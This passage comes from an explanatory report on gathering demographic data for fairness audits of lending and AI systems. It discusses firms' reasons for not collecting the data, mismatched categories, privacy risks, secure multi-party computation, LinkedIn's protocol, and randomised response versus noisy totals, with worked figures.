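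Companies also had their own reasons for not asking people about group membership. Lawyers feared that evidence of a disparity would come out in a lawsuit, especially if the company had no plan to correct it. Managers expected a question about race to bring bad publicity, although public criticism of a biased product sometimes persuaded them to start collecting the data. Some fairness teams had to justify the cost by showing that better data would help the company meet its ordinary business targets, and when they couldn't, the company might drop the work.

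Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers for *The Fair Lending Model*. Lenders generally had customers' own answers about race only for mortgages, and tested their other products with estimates of race. This was true even though US law has prohibited discrimination in lending for about fifty years, and every participant at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair lending team.

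Estimated group labels became standard after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau indicated that lenders could use them for testing. Black and colleagues conclude that this created a "perverse incentive" to avoid asking people directly. A lender could satisfy its regulator without the cost, awkwardness or legal risk of a survey, but it then had no true labels to check its estimates against. Firms also had little interest in testing for characteristics beyond race and sex, because regulators had not objected when they didn't, and data on disability was especially hard to get.

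These interviews took place before the bureau removed its effects test in 2026. Several participants said firms tested for disparities because they feared regulators, so lenders probably have less reason to collect group labels now.

The problem extends beyond lending. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025) surveyed 61 AI practitioners between October and December 2024. When asked about the difficulty of finding diverse data, 49% named the lack of comprehensive and accurate demographic data. While 62% said their organisations anonymised data, which can remove the details needed to find a disparity, only 41% said their organisations checked datasets for bias.

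None of these studies used a random sample. All three recruited people partly through professional networks, and just over half of the people Malik and colleagues surveyed had five years' experience or less. The interviews are good evidence of why organisations don't collect labels, but they can't show how common each reason is.

### Categories that do not fit people or countries

Ethnic categories that work in one country may be meaningless in another. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One pointed out that race does not work the same way in South Asia as in the United States. Others thought it was wrong to record only two genders, but had used medical data that did so because nothing better was available. Some wanted to know the backgrounds of the workers who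 labelled their data, but the companies supplying the workers withheld this information or local law prohibited asking for it.

The same label can also mean different things. One of the platforms that Andrus and colleagues studied recorded gender as male, female, custom or unknown. "Unknown" covered both people who had refused to say and people who had not provided an answer. An analyst who treated these people as one group would learn little about either kind.

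A form that offers only "A" and "B" can hide disparities within a group. Suppose group B consists of two communities, one with 6,000 applicants and a 30% approval rate, and the other with 4,000 applicants and a 17.5% rate. Their combined approval rate is 25%, as in the main example. The first community has the same approval rate as group A, while the second is 12.5 points behind.

More detailed categories don't always require more labels. The second community makes up only 4% of applicants, but its gap is so large that about 1,930 random labels would be enough to detect it, compared with 6,620 for the five-point gap in group B as a whole. But the lender would have to know which communities to distinguish before it wrote the question. An open text box would let people describe themselves, but someone would later have to decide how to group the answers. Rare answers also make people easier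 to identify.

### The case against collecting

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes several risks to people whose group an organisation records. The data are unusually private, and the organisation may misclassify people or later use the labels in ways they never expected. A list that a lender made to check its loans for bias could help a government find members of a minority. Whole communities can also suffer if an organisation's categories misrepresent them, or if it defines unfair treatment without consulting them.

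An audit may place a heavier burden on each person in the group it is meant to help. The most efficient audit in the section on measurement used about 1,210 labels from group B, the minority, and 1,280 from group A. That is 12% of applicants in group B and 1.4% of those in group A, so an applicant in group B would be more than eight times as likely to have to share sensitive information. A random sample spreads the burden evenly but needs more than twice as many labels in total.

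Refusing to take part can also put people at a disadvantage. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), in *I Prefer Not To Say*, studied models that use optional information, such as data from a fitness app that an insurer offers its customers. An ordinary model can learn that people who decline the app tend to be less healthy, which can lead the insurer to charge them more. In the paper's experiments, predictions for people who declined were up to almost 20% worse than their other information justified.

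The lender would have a similar problem if its model could see who had left the ethnicity question blank. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B answered, group B would make up 18% of the people who didn't answer, compared with 10% of all applicants, so a blank would be a proxy for ethnicity. Leemann and colleagues propose giving anyone who declines the best prediction for everyone with the same basic information, including people who shared more. A simpler solution is for the lender to keep the question and its answers out of the model's inputs.

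Finally, people may share their ethnicity and get nothing in return. Black and colleagues found that a lender's fair lending team could usually only advise. Business managers decided whether to replace a model that produced a disparity, and many rejected any alternative that was even slightly less accurate.

The main argument for collecting group labels despite the risk of misuse is that disparities continue if nobody measures them. Osoba and colleagues make this argument while accepting that misuse does the most harm to the people the measurement should protect. Andrus and Villeneuve consider two other responses to the risk: technical privacy protections, and giving people a say in how an organisation collects and uses their data.

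Technical protections can reduce leaks and misuse, but they can't fix a category that doesn't fit or make a manager act on a result. Shared control could help with both. Before sending its survey, the lender could let representatives of group B help choose the categories, and publish how large a gap would oblige it to change its model. If it won't make any such commitment, the case for asking people is much weaker.

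### Limiting who can see the labels

The simplest protection is to let few people see the labels. Many US lenders give demographic data to the staff who test models for fairness but not to those who build them, so that nobody can put race into a model. This requires no extra labels, but it can make a disparity harder to correct. Some of the engineers Black and colleagues interviewed were not allowed to see the test results and were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

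As a compromise, one lender let its engineers submit models to an automatic tool that reported signs of bias without showing anyone's race. The lender limited how often they could use it, because an engineer who tested 150 slightly different models could work out information about the groups from the reports. The limit also makes it less likely that a model looks fair by chance.

Outside auditors need a different arrangement. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of one model that predicted reoffending and another that predicted health insurance coverage. They found that removing or obscuring information in individual records could greatly increase the error in the measured gaps between groups. An auditor who needs only approval rates may do better with accurate totals than with altered records.

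### Computing with labels that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation lets organisations calculate a result from data that none of them can see in full. He and colleagues describe a version for job applicants that splits each group label into two numbers. If x is the label, written as a number, and r is a random number, the two shares are

c₁ = x + r and c₂ = x − r

The company keeps one share and a trusted third party keeps the other. Neither share reveals the label x on its own if r comes from a wide enough range, but the average of the two shares is exactly x.

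Suppose the lender uses 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and wants to know how many of three approved applicants belong to group B.

| Applicant | True label | Random number | Lender's share | Custodian's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 38 | −36 |
| Second | 0 | −12 | −12 | 12 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | 2 | | 32 | −28 |

Each side adds up its own column and reveals only the total. Half the difference between the totals, (32 − 28) / 2, gives the correct count of 2, and neither side learns who the two people are. The method adds no error to the result, so the audit still needs 6,620 labels. In Boston, a council that promotes equal pay has used secure computation to compare employers' wages by gender and race.

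The protection fails if the lender and the custodian combine their shares. In the version He and colleagues describe, the third party also briefly handles the true label while splitting it, though an applicant's own phone could do the splitting instead. A total for very few people can also reveal their labels. If the lender asked for the count with and without one applicant, the difference would show that person's group, so the custodian has to refuse such requests.

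LinkedIn uses a related method within one company. A paper by a team at the company, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), gave an early account of it, and Osoba and colleagues describe the version now in use. One team holds information about race, and another holds the results of the system under test:

1. The fairness team adds noise to members' survey answers, combines them with the estimates, and adjusts any probability that is close to certain.
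2. Both teams encrypt members' identifiers, each with its own key. The result is the same whichever key comes first, so the teams can match records without revealing who is in them.
3. The product team encrypts its results, such as whether the system made an error about each member. The fairness team multiplies each result by the member's probability of belonging to a group and adds everything up without decrypting it.
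4. The fairness team multiplies this total, and the sum of the probabilities, by the same random number.
5. The product team decrypts both and divides one by the other, which cancels the random number.

If the error total is 30 and the probabilities add up to 200, multiplying both by a random number, such as 7, gives 210 and 1,400. The product team learns that the group's error rate is 15% but not either original figure. The company then deletes all the individual data. Because both teams work for the same company, this protects members from leaks and from misuse by one team, but less so if the company decides to combine the data.

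LinkedIn's test for bias also needs more data than an ordinary one. It calculates an uncertainty range for each group and reports a disparity only if some of the ranges don't overlap. Under this rule, with 95% ranges, the lender's 6,620 labels would give it only a 62% chance of detecting its gap. The lender would need about 9,400 labels to bring that chance back to 80%.

People also have to accept the arrangement. He et al. explained secure computation to their job seekers with pictures, checked that they had understood, and asked them to rate various designs from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable). The analysis covers 795 of the job seekers.

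| Feature | Option | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Anonymous and encrypted | 76 |
| | The same, with the data split between organisations | 86 |
| Who stores the data | Research centre | 77 |
| | Non-profit organisation | 73 |
| | Specialised company | 57 |
| Who runs the check | Auditor or regulator | 74 |
| | Company that develops hiring systems | 64 |
| Payment | None | 40 |
| | $1 gift card | 59 |
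| | $5 gift card | 80 |

When participants ranked the features directly, they put protection first and payment last. When they chose between complete designs, payment influenced their choices most and protection came fourth. A lender that relied on the direct rankings might therefore spend too much on encryption and too little on payment. However, European law requires consent to be freely given, and a high payment can make it less free.

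Non-white participants were more willing than white participants to accept basic protection (80 versus 74) and storage by a company (61 versus 54). This is some evidence against the fear that minorities will be the least willing to take part. But the participants had already signed up to answer surveys for money, and nobody had to hand over any data under these designs. A lender can use the scores to help choose a design, but not to predict how many applicants would answer.

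### Adding noise to each answer

With randomised response, the lender never holds a reliable label for anyone. The applicant's device keeps the true answer with a set probability and otherwise replaces it with another one at random. For k possible groups, Osoba and colleagues give the probability of keeping the true answer as

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, the device keeps the true answer 73% of the time with two groups, but would keep it only 35% of the time with LinkedIn's six categories.

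This protects each applicant well. If the lender's records list an applicant as group B, the chance that the applicant belongs to group B is only 23%. Group A is nine times as large, so most applicants listed as group B are members of group A whose answers the device changed.

The same errors make the gap much harder to measure. The approval rate is 28.8% among people recorded as group B and 29.8% among those recorded as group A, so the recorded gap is 0.96 points instead of 5. The lender knows how often the device changes an answer, so it can multiply the recorded gap by 5.2 to estimate the true gap, but this also multiplies the sampling error. The next table applies the usual audit calculation to the noisy labels.

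| True answer kept | ε | Recorded gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | No noise | 5.0 points | 6,620 |
| 95% of the time | 3 | 3.4 points | 11,100 |
| 88% | 2 | 2.2 points | 21,200 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.96 points | 81,000 |

At the strongest setting, the lender needs answers from about 81,000 people, 12 times as many as without noise. It would have to ask almost everyone on file, and many would not reply. If the two groups were the same size, the lender would need only 4.7 times as many answers as without noise. Randomised response therefore increases the number of answers needed most when one group is a small minority, whose members may have the most reason to want it.

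Adding noise to the totals would reduce the number of labels the lender needs from 81,000 to about 6,900. Suppose the lender counts the approved and refused people in each group correctly, then changes each of the four counts at random by about three people. This gives a privacy guarantee of the same strength, ε = 1, against anyone who sees only the published counts. The noise adds a typical error of about 0.3 points to group B's approval rate, which already has a sampling error of 1.7 points.

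Other results support this calculation. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, as reported by He and colleagues, noisy totals stayed reliable with 1,000 records at an ε of about 0.5, and with more than 5,000 at about 0.05. The advantage also applies to reducing a disparity. In *Fairness Meets Privacy*, Say, Denis and Pinot (2025) add noise while adjusting a finished model towards demographic parity. They prove that the remaining disparity shrinks in proportion to log(N)/√N, where N is the number of records used for the adjustment. That is nearly as fast as the best methods without noise.

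Adding noise to the totals protects people only from those who see the results, because someone still has to hold the true labels. To avoid anyone holding them, the lender could have each applicant's phone split the label into two shares, one for the lender and one for a custodian, and have the noise added to the totals before either of them sees the results.
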